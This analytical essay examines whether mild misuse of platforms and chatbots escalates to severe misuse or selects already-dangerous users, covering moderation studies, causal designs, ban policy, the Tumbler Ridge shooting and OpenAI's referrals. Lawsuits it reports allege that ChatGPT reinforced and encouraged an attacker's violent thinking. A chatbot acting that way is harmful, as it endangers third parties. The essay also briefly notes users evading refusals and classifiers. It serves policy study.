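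| | Ordinary opening comments | Troll posts first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

A bad mood and other people's trolling together almost doubled the rate of trolling. The participants' characters can't explain the increase, because the researchers decided who got which quiz and which comments. The definition of trolling was broad enough to include sarcasm and irrelevant remarks, which is presumably why the rate was 35 percent even in the group exposed to neither influence.

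The experiment shows that misbehaviour depends on circumstances, but it doesn't test escalation. Cheng and colleagues varied the participants' mood and what other people had written, not the participants' own earlier trolling.

Cheng and colleagues studied the effect of a person's own behaviour using 16.5 million posts on CNN.com from December 2012 to August 2013. They paired users in the same discussion who had written the same number of posts and had never been flagged before. One user in each pair then had a post flagged in that discussion. In the next discussion they joined, 4.6 percent of the newly flagged users had their first post there flagged, compared with 2.1 percent of the others. Because nobody in the comparison had an earlier flag, they thought it unlikely that some users were simply trolls.

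That inference is weaker than it sounds, because two people with clean records can still be very different. Suppose that a tenth of these users have a 9 percent chance of a flag on any post, the rest have a 1.4 percent chance, and flags don't affect anyone's later behavior. The chance of a flag on the next post would then be 4.6 percent after a flagged post and 2.1 percent after an unflagged one, the same as on CNN.com. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they required at least five earlier posts, but a user with a 9 percent chance of a flag on each post has a 62 percent chance of making five posts without one.

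The timing suggests that mood contributes to repeat flags. A user's next post was most likely to be flagged if it came within five minutes of the first flagged post, and less likely as more time passed. Anger that lasts half an hour can cause both posts without the first causing the second. Cheng and colleagues note that people with better self-control may also wait longer before posting.

They also compared how well different facts predicted whether a post would be flagged, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The preceding posts in the discussion scored 0.74 and the user's overall record scored 0.66, so they concluded that trolling is more situational than innate. But they had excluded banned users and users whose posts had all been deleted, who were probably the most disposed to troll. *Will You Become the Next Troll?*, a later study that models sequences of trolling, describes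 it as both self-driven and socially induced, which seems a fairer summary of this evidence.

If other people's trolling is contagious, hiding it should reduce trolling. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 members. In the second, a filter cut the offensive posts members saw by 95 percent. Over the next 60 days, those members wrote about as much offensive content as members without the filter.

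This counts against strong contagion on Nextdoor, where people use their real names and addresses, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Members wrote so few offensive comments that, by the paper's own figures, the trial could reliably detect only a fall of roughly half or more. It could easily have missed an effect like the one in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where replacing the troll posts with ordinary comments lowered trolling by about a quarter among participants who had taken the easy quiz.

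### A safeguard that arrives in stages

Providers often release a new safeguard to some users before others. If they choose the order at random, the release is also a trial, and it is easier to defend because everybody eventually gets the protection. Nextdoor released the first trial's filter in five waves between August and October 2022, and randomly assigned members within each wave. The filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12 percent, mainly because a member had to report a comment before the system could hide it.

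When the order isn't random, researchers compare changes instead of levels, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

*effect = change in the early group − change in the late group over the same months*

A safeguard might reach Canadian users in March and American users in June. Between February and May, the rate of severe misuse among mild violators might fall from 2.0 to 1.6 percent in Canada and from 2.4 to 2.2 percent in the United States. The estimated effect of the safeguard would be a fall of 0.2 percentage points, which is Canada's 0.4-point fall minus the 0.2-point fall in the United States, where the safeguard was not yet in place.

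The method assumes that, without the safeguard, both groups would have changed by the same amount. This assumption fails if the provider starts where misuse is rising fastest, or releases a new model in Canada in the same month. It also fails if an unusually bad month prompted the release, because the next month would probably have been better anyway. Researchers can check whether the two groups were moving in parallel before the release, which would support the assumption but not prove it. Canadian users are a poor comparison for the Americans in the June release, because by then they have had the safeguard for three months and may still be adapting to it.

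*Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) applies the method to a mass ban on Reddit, using 53 million comments that nearly 34,000 users wrote over 14 months. Mass bans are hard to study this way because they reach all their targets at about the same time, which leaves no later-banned group for comparison. The comparison group has to be users the ban did not affect, and their behaviour might have developed differently even without the ban.

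### Just above and just below a threshold

Many moderation systems score each message and act when the score passes a fixed line. With a line at 0.80, a message that scores 0.801 leads to a warning and one that scores 0.799 doesn't, though the two are practically the same. Comparing the users who sent them is almost as good as assigning warnings at random. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

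Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West used it on 412 million Facebook comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above a lower threshold, Facebook hid the comment from most readers. Above a higher one, it deleted the comment and warned the author. The lines were blurred, because other systems and reports from users also affected what Facebook deleted. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

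*effect of deletion = jump in later violations / jump in the chance of deletion*

For example, if crossing the line raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, each deletion would have prevented an average of 0.12 violations.

That is close to the result for commenters with no recent violations. Just below the deletion line, they had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the next week, and deletion cut that by 0.12, or about half. They also wrote about a third fewer comments, which accounts for part of the drop. Over 28 days, the reduction in violations was 0.19, while the estimated effect on commenting had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Commenters with one recent violation, whom Facebook therefore also suspended for a day, had 0.28 fewer violations over 28 days. Hiding a comment had no detectable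 effect on the person who wrote it.

The design fails if people can keep their comments just below a threshold, for instance by rewording a comment until it passes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no pile-up of comments below either threshold, and commenters on the two sides had behaved alike beforehand. The outcome measure is a bigger concern, because Facebook's own moderation systems decided what counted as a later violation. Someone who learned to phrase threats in ways those systems missed would appear to have reformed. The result also applies only to borderline comments, and people who write blatant threats may react differently.

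In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced violations by the other participants. That is good for Facebook, but it also means that one person's treatment changed other people's behaviour.

People on both sides of the line had written nearly the same thing, so the comparison isolates the effect of what Facebook did next. It can't show how writing it affected them. An AI provider could run the same analysis on old records without withholding protection from anyone, but it would need a fine-grained score. ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, bans people after three removals in six months, and someone with three removals is not nearly identical to someone with two. If crossing an AI provider's threshold brings a warning, closer scrutiny and a human review all at once, the comparison measures their combined effect.

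Deleting and hiding comments may have had different effects because Facebook told users when it deleted a comment, whereas hiding normally happens without notice. Grüning and Katsaros think this explains why hiding had no effect. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notice, because deletion also applied to comments with higher scores and removed them completely. Their explanation is still plausible, since it is hard to see how a penalty could deter someone who never learns of it.

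### Separating the offence from the punishment

Users often behave better after a moderator removes one of their comments, but they might have calmed down anyway. On ChangeMyView, the share of a user's comments that broke the rules rose before a removal and fell afterwards, as would happen if people got steadily angrier, lashed out and then cooled off.

Srinivasan and colleagues used moderators' delays to separate the effect of a removal from that of the outburst before it. Moderators took more than two hours to remove the comment in about 40 percent of cases, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers matched each of these users with another whose removal came slightly later, and compared how the two changed over the same interval. They had 775 matched cases when measuring comments in other discussions. Users broke fewer rules immediately after a removal, while those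 whose comments had not yet been removed showed no similar improvement. Swearing did not change detectably.

So the removal itself did some good. But the result covers only the next comment, and only people who were active enough to write during the delay and then came back. AI providers have similar delays when human reviewers take a few days to reach a flag, but these would usually be too short to observe anything as rare as ransomware.

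### Strict and lenient reviewers

Human reviewers differ in how readily they punish, and if a provider hands out cases at random, a user's luck in the draw works like a weak coin flip. Economists have studied court sentences in this way, using the differences between judges. Suppose that reviewer A warns 70 percent of the users whose cases come up and reviewer B warns 50 percent. Later, 1.8 percent of A's users and 2.0 percent of B's attempt something severe. The estimated effect of a warning is

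*(1.8 − 2.0) / (0.70 − 0.50) = −1 percentage point*

This applies only to users whom A would warn and B would not, so it doesn't cover flagrant cases, where both would warn the user.

The calculation works only if cases reach reviewers at random, but a provider may send fraud to one specialist and the hardest cases to its most senior staff. The reviewer must also affect the user only through the decision to warn. A strict reviewer may write harsher messages, or search for the user's other accounts and find more misuse there. Finally, A must be stricter than B on every type of case. If A is stricter on fraud but more lenient on threats, some users would get a warning only from B, and the estimate would combine comparisons that run in opposite directions.

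The provider also has to keep the cases its reviewers dismissed. ChangeMyView's records name the 43 moderators who removed comments but don't identify the comments a moderator read and left alone. Its moderators also don't receive cases at random.

The same approach could test what a warning should say. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of how Reddit users behave after moderation, found that elaborate explanations were associated with more resistance when the violation was serious. For the worst violations, moderation reduced participation without making people comply. If moderators write longer explanations to people who already seem hostile, this association would appear even if the explanations had no effect. Random assignment to reviewers who habitually write long or short explanations would help show whether longer explanations increase resistance.

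### How large a trial would have to be

No published trial has randomly assigned chatbot users to different responses and then counted severe misuse. The closest is the four-week study mentioned earlier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice and expressive voice) with three types of conversation. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

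The study shows that researchers can vary a chatbot's features at random, follow real people for a month and learn about their lives outside the chatbot, which account records don't cover. It also shows how a statistical adjustment can reintroduce selection into a randomized experiment. The assigned conditions had no significant effect overall, but the March 2025 version of the paper reports that people with voice chatbots ended up less lonely than people with text chatbots, after adjustment for time spent. The assignment partly determined that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. People who spend six minutes a day with a text chatbot may differ from people who spend six minutes a day with an engaging voice, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of voice. A trial of warnings would make the same mistake if it adjusted for how many messages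 people sent after the warning.

Each condition had about 109 people, which is enough for a rough comparison of average questionnaire scores. But if 2 percent of people committed severe misuse, each condition would have only about two cases.

A standard formula gives the size a misuse trial would need. Let *r* be the rate of severe misuse without the warning and *s* the rate with it:

*users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r(1 − r) + s(1 − s)] / (r − s)²*

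The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent takes about 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or 10,800 users in each group. The provider would expect 216 severe cases without the warning and 162 with it. All 21,600 users must already have a mild violation to be warned about.

| Situation | Rates compared | Users per group |
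|---|---|---|
| Warning cuts severe misuse by a quarter | 2.0% and 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Same, but the provider detects only half of severe misuse | 1.0% and 0.75% | 21,800 |
| Same, but severe misuse is a tenth as common | 0.2% and 0.15% | 110,000 |
| Silent change that prevents a tenth of mild misuse | 2.0% and 1.9% | 300,000 |

The last row shows a test of escalation under three assumptions: everyone in the trial is about to commit mild misuse, doing so adds one percentage point to a person's chance of severe misuse, and the change stops one person in ten from doing it. (Twitter's prompt led people to cancel 9 percent of their offensive tweets.) Even with an effect that strong, the two groups' rates of severe misuse would differ by only 0.1 percentage points. It is therefore much easier to test whether warnings work than whether mild misuse leads to severe misuse, and only the largest providers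 could attempt the second test.

### Users who leave

All these designs lose track of people who go elsewhere. On ChangeMyView, people whose comments moderators had removed were more likely to leave the forum, and Srinivasan and colleagues could not tell how they would have behaved if they had stayed. The same paper cites a study of Reddit's 2015 ban on several hate communities, after which former members who stayed active on Reddit cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. That figure excludes everyone who quit, who may have been the most committed members.

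*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), summarising later research, likewise says that many users leave or become less toxic after platforms remove people or communities. Leaving and becoming less toxic are very different outcomes for a provider worried about ransomware. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite evidence that such bans reduce activity and recruitment but sometimes lead to smaller, more radical groups elsewhere. For example, far-right groups on the messaging service Telegram grew very rapidly around the time mainstream sites were banning far-right figures.

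This problem is worst in a trial of bans. A banned account can't commit severe misuse, so the provider's records will show none from it, whatever the person does next. In a trial of warnings, the provider loses track of only the users who leave, and it can at least report how many left each group. It could also survey them, though people who left to commit severe misuse elsewhere are unlikely to reply.

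The departures could cancel out the warning's apparent benefit. In the trial with 10,800 users per group, the warning appeared to prevent 54 severe cases. If it also drove away an extra 2 percent of users, or 216 people, and 54 of them attempted severe misuse on another service, the whole benefit would disappear. That would be a quarter of those who left, more than ten times the rate among unwarned users. This seems high for a random group of mild violators, but less so for users who responded to a warning by moving to a service that doesn't issue them.

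## What the answer changes for warnings, bans and referrals

A provider has to decide what to do about a user who asks for fake reviews without waiting for a trial with hundreds of thousands of users. Some decisions depend only on whether mild misuse predicts severe misuse, which a provider can estimate from reasonably good records. Others depend on whether mild misuse causes severe misuse, and a provider that guesses wrong may focus on the wrong people.

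### Prediction and prevention

In the invented service with 100,000 users, 1,580 people commit mild misuse in the first month and about 110 commit severe misuse in the second. Thirty of the 110 were among the first month's mild violators. Reviewers who watched only the mild violators would be watching 1.6 percent of users and would cover 27 percent of the second month's severe violators. These figures are the same under selection and escalation, so the provider can use a mild flag to decide whom to watch without knowing which explanation is right.

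Suppose the provider could stop all 1,580 people from committing the mild misuse without frightening them. On the earlier figures, this would prevent none of the 110 severe cases under pure selection, about 29 under pure escalation and about 15 under the mixture of the two.

The table compares this with other responses. It shows how many severe cases each would prevent in the following month if a warning cut severe misuse by a quarter and banned users stayed away.

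| Response | Users affected | Avoided under selection | Avoided under pure escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent all mild misuse | 1,580 | 0 | 29 |
| Warn after one violation | 1,580 | 8 | 8 |
| Ban after one violation | 1,580 | 30 | 30 |
| Ban after violations in two consecutive months | 190 | 9 | 4 |
| Block half of all severe attempts | 100,000 | 55 | 55 |

Banning everyone after one violation stops at most 30 severe cases and removes 1,550 people who would not have committed severe misuse that month. Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad the severe misuse is. Let *p* be a user's chance of severe misuse, *d* the share of banned users who would do the same thing on another service, *H* the harm of one severe case and *C* the cost of cutting one person off. A ban does more good than harm when

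*p × (1 − d) × H > C*

If *p* is 1.9 percent and no banned users would move elsewhere, a ban is justified only if one severe case is at least about 52 times as bad as one lost account. If half would move elsewhere, it has to be 105 times as bad. Help with a biological weapon would easily be bad enough, but a clumsy phishing email probably would not.

### How long a ban should last

A ban prevents about the same number of severe cases in its first month under either explanation, but many more over the rest of the year under selection. Under selection, the 600 high-liability users among the 1,580 stay dangerous, so a year's ban prevents about 360 severe cases. Under pure escalation, the effect of mild misuse lasts only a month, after which the violators are much like everyone else. A year's ban then prevents about 50 cases, more than half of them in the first month.

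A permanent ban therefore makes most sense under selection. Under escalation, a short suspension could achieve much of the same benefit, depending on what drives the escalation. A suspension might outlast anger or a habit, but someone who has learned how to get past a refusal will still know how when it ends.

Repeat violations also mean different things under selection and escalation. Under selection, 38 percent of users with one month of mild misuse have a high liability, compared with 95 percent of those with two consecutive months. If the provider waits for the second violation, it bans far fewer people, and about one in 21 of them would commit severe misuse the next month, instead of one in 52 if it bans after the first. However, 30 severe cases occur while it waits. In the pure-escalation version, everybody starts out identical, so the provider learns nothing new about the person from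 a second violation, and waiting for one only gives users time to escalate. Strict rules for repeat offenders are easier to justify as a way to identify the people most disposed to misuse than as a way to stop escalation, which is how people often defend them.

Relaxing scrutiny after a quiet period is also reasonable, whether the danger came from the misuse or from the person. In the selection version, someone who commits mild misuse in January and then nothing for six months has only a 7 percent chance of being a high-liability user.

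### Matching the response to the explanation

Preventing minor misuse to prevent serious misuse makes sense only if escalation is real. For example, a provider might make its chatbot less useful for fake reviews, so that beginners never earn money from them. If selection is the explanation instead, this would still reduce fake reviews, which may be reason enough to do it, but the provider shouldn't count less ransomware among the benefits.

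Warnings make sense under both explanations, because they can deter people regardless of what made them dangerous. The trials described earlier support this, at least for behaviour soon after the warning. If escalation is the right explanation, a warning also helps by reducing later mild misuse, and it should come at the first violation, before the user has learned or earned much from misuse. If selection is right, the timing matters less, but continuing after a clear warning is evidence about a user's intentions.

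Limits on dangerous capabilities also make sense under both explanations, and they reach users who haven't been flagged. In the invented service, 80 of the 110 severe cases come from users with no violation in the previous month. A provider that refuses ransomware requests only from users with a record would miss all 80. Refusing these requests from everyone slightly inconveniences many people, including security researchers with good reasons to ask. Providers can reduce that inconvenience by checking who the researchers are and giving them more access.

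Monitoring works under both explanations, but reviewers should focus on different parts of the user's history. If mild misuse makes severe misuse more likely only for a while, they should give most weight to the last few weeks. If the user's disposition matters most, they should look at the whole history, including other accounts.

Supporting the user makes sense in cases that don't fit either explanation well. Someone who has lost a job or is losing touch with reality may commit both mild and severe misuse because of that trouble. A ban treats this temporary condition as permanent. Help might reduce both kinds of misuse, though it would do little to stop a fraudster who is not in distress.

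### Rules for repeat violations

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a graduated response to people who use ChatGPT to look for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the user to help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. If the user repeats the violation, OpenAI may restrict access for longer and eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

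The warning and the offer of help make sense under either explanation. The pause could interrupt a developing habit, and as a penalty it might deter the user from trying again. It can't do much about a settled sexual interest in children, which is presumably why the later steps are much harsher.

OpenAI's rules on violence have a similar structure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times. OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to help commit violence, so a user whose misuse starts at that level gets no series of warnings.

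Anthropic uses more sensitive filters on repeat violators, which puts more emphasis on detection. Microsoft first lets Azure customers explain or fix a problem. This suits business accounts, because the person misusing the model is often one of the business's customers, and banning the account would punish all the others.

Any of these companies can close an account, but the person may go to a competitor. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. A ban on one service could therefore alert other companies, but a mistaken flag could spread the same way.

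### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

The main primary document on OpenAI's part in the case is O'Leary's letter to Canada's AI minister, sent 16 days after the attack. OpenAI had banned the attacker's first account in June 2025 but judged that the account did not meet the threshold for a referral. OpenAI found her second account only after the attack and then shared it with the police.

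By the time of the letter, OpenAI had relaxed its criteria. Under the newer rules, a case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today.

That admission is important because it means the handling of the case depended on where OpenAI had set its threshold. It doesn't show that the reviewers misapplied the old rules, or that the police would have prevented the attack. O'Leary also dated the work on new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so at least some of it probably came before the attack. She did not mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. When a provider lowers its threshold for referrals, it should review old cases that would now meet it.

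In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police to the banned account (Daily Hive, *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The apology is not an admission of legal liability.

### What the lawsuits allege

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, brought by victims' families, survivors, the government of British Columbia and the local school district, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The lawsuits make two different claims.

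The first claim is that OpenAI should have told the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to one of the April complaints, described by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's leadership decided against it. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold at the time.

The second claim is that ChatGPT made the attacker more dangerous. The plaintiffs argue that the GPT-4o model was a defective product that accepted and reinforced violent thinking instead of discouraging it. The suits filed in September accuse OpenAI of giving the attacker "substantial assistance and encouragement". One suit also alleges that she kept discussing violent scenarios on her second account, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge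 shooting*.

Only the second claim, about reinforcement, concerns escalation. It depends on whether the attacker would have been less likely to kill if ChatGPT had answered differently. A company could be wrong not to report a dangerous person even if its product had no influence on that person, so the claim about reporting depends on whether OpenAI could have predicted the violence and whether the police could have stopped it.

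These remain allegations, and the Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon separates them from the admitted facts in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a column on AI law. OpenAI accepts that it closed the account and didn't call the police, but denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral, or whether one would have prevented the attack. Jeong also points out that OpenAI may have had a legal duty to report the account even if it fell below the company's internal threshold, because a court could decide that the threshold was too high.

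OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, had compared ChatGPT to a psychotherapist, because California requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

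In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that a claim fails even if the alleged facts are true. If OpenAI wins on these arguments, the court may never decide whether the chatbot influenced the attacker.

### Why one case can't show escalation

We don't know what the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have done without her conversations with ChatGPT. She may already have been planning violence when she first described it to ChatGPT, in which case the chats were a symptom. Or the chats may have turned a fantasy into a plan. Both explanations are consistent with her account being flagged in June and her attack in February.

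It isn't even clear that the case moved from mild to severe. According to the complaint, as described by Michigan Public, OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", which would be near the top of any severity scale. The known sequence begins with talk of serious violence and ends with serious violence eight months later, and the public knows very little about the time in between.

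People also tend to merge separate questions about whether the attack would have been prevented if ChatGPT had argued with the attacker, if OpenAI had left the account open and watched it, or if the police had visited the house. Each step would have changed something different, so showing that one would have worked wouldn't show that another would have. Even if a police visit would have stopped her, that wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had encouraged her.

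The best evidence about this person is the thousands of messages she exchanged with ChatGPT, which OpenAI wants the court to keep sealed. The case for reinforcement becomes weaker if they show that she arrived with a finished plan, and much stronger if they show that ChatGPT proposed a target or method she hadn't considered and she then adopted it. Messages that only grow more violent would be weak evidence either way, because the conversation may have changed her intentions or she may have been describing a change that had other causes.

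Even a clear answer about her wouldn't tell OpenAI how common escalation is. We would need to know about users who had similar conversations and hurt nobody. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 people for violent activity in the same month and one of them carried out an attack. A policy for that group has to be right for the other 999 as well. If we focus on the attacker because of what happened later, we make the same error as when we look back through ransomware users' histories and find fake reviews.

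### Changes after the attack

OpenAI has since made it easier for ChatGPT to respond to what a user said earlier. Its safety summaries are short notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation to another. They rely only on prediction, so they would be useful whether the explanation is escalation or selection. OpenAI reports that in cases of possible harm to others, safe responses improved by 52 percent across conversations, as noted above, but by only 16 percent within a single long conversation. In cases of suicide and self-harm, they improved by 39 percent across conversations and 50 percent within a single one.

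These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels. An increase from 20 to 30 percent and one from 60 to 91 percent are both improvements of roughly 52 percent, but the first would still leave most dangerous cases unsolved. The test conversations were also designed to imitate high-risk situations, so they can't show how often the system prevents harm in real ones.

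OpenAI also checked the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score is a little worrying, since an error in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the notes for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

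The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biology and computer security. They don't yet cover a user who moves from fake reviews to ransomware. OpenAI also doesn't mention carrying a summary over from a banned account to a new one, the gap that mattered in Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October 2026. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Everyone will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. The first change depends on OpenAI spotting the dangerous users, while the second also applies to those it has missed. The second will also limit what historians and journalists can learn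 from ChatGPT.

A more cautious answer harms a wrongly suspected user much less than a ban does, so OpenAI can reasonably give one on weaker evidence. But it did not define the warning signs. If ChatGPT becomes more cautious without telling the user, the user can't dispute the suspicion, and the change won't deter anyone who doesn't notice it.

### Two hundred referrals

In the same post, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. We therefore can't tell from the total whether the relaxed criteria led to more referrals, or whether the referrals were good ones. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed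 to including those details.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

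His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, investigators can't tell whether he raised the idea of violence himself or agreed to something the chatbot had suggested, or whether he was writing fiction with it. A referral that includes both sides of the conversation would be fairer to the user and would preserve the evidence needed to study escalation.

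Picking out the right people to refer is very difficult. Suppose a service has 200 million users, and 200 of them are planning serious violence. An automated system catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 180 planners and about 200,000 other people. If human reviewers then recognise 90 percent of the planners they see and wrongly refer only one in 1,000 of the others, the police would receive 162 correct referrals and about 200 mistaken ones.

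An earlier violation raises the chance that a user is planning an attack, but the chance remains small. If it starts at one in a million and a violation multiplies it by 23.5, as mild misuse did for the chance of severe misuse in the invented service, it rises to about one in 43,000. This is true under both escalation and selection. Reviewers need evidence about what the person is planning now, which the number of past flags doesn't provide.

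### Privacy and mistaken bans

Users tell chatbots things they would tell few other people, and searching those conversations for the rare dangerous one exposes the private conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI says its reviewers see limited information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These precautions are worth having, but reviewers still read private conversations. If people expect to be reported to the police for violent thoughts, some will stop mentioning them to a chatbot that might have directed them to help.

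Jeong writes that a company faces legal risk whether or not it reports a user. If it reports nothing, victims may accuse it of negligence, and if it volunteers the user's conversations, that user may accuse it of breaking privacy law. In South Korea, the privacy dispute would depend on whether an exception for urgent threats to life or physical safety applied. Jeong also notes that companies have an incentive not to look for danger, since a court may hold those that look to a higher standard because they knew more.

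A legal duty to report could reduce that incentive if it also covered companies that fail to look. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said that cases like Tumbler Ridge expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. But if the law punishes only missed threats, companies will protect themselves by sending the police far too many weak cases.

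Mistaken bans are the other common objection. A ban can be mistaken because the user never broke the rule, or excessive because the user broke a minor rule and was no danger to anyone, as with the 1,550 people in the invented service. OpenAI reviews bans when users appeal. Anthropic also accepts appeals, and 11 percent of them succeeded in the first half of 2026. The share of all bans that were wrong could be higher or lower, because people who know they deserved a ban may not appeal, and some innocent people don't bother.

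An appeal can correct the first kind of mistake but not the second, because the person did break the rule. To avoid excessive bans, the provider has to make the penalty proportionate to the violation and to the danger it can predict. Someone who appeals should also be able to find out which violation the provider is relying on, because a false flag on their record can make every later decision harsher.

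Providers make the opposite mistake too. A woman suing OpenAI says she reported a user who was stalking her, and that OpenAI called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If she is right, OpenAI had evidence from outside the chats and did not use it. A victim's report can show what the user is doing to a real person, information that a record of flags lacks.

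Telling a family member is less drastic than telling the police, but it requires alerts that work. OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts in some dangerous situations, and since July 2026 also when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts. They did not test threats to other people, and the alerts may work better for those. Still, a parent who trusts the alerts may assume nothing is wrong when none arrive.

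Jeong recommends that companies settle in advance who decides whether to report and how to judge whether a threat is specific and imminent, and that they keep a record nobody can alter afterwards. Such a record would help a court or a user who disputes a referral. It should include the cases that reviewers dismissed, because without them nobody can work out how often people with similar warning signs turned out to be harmless.
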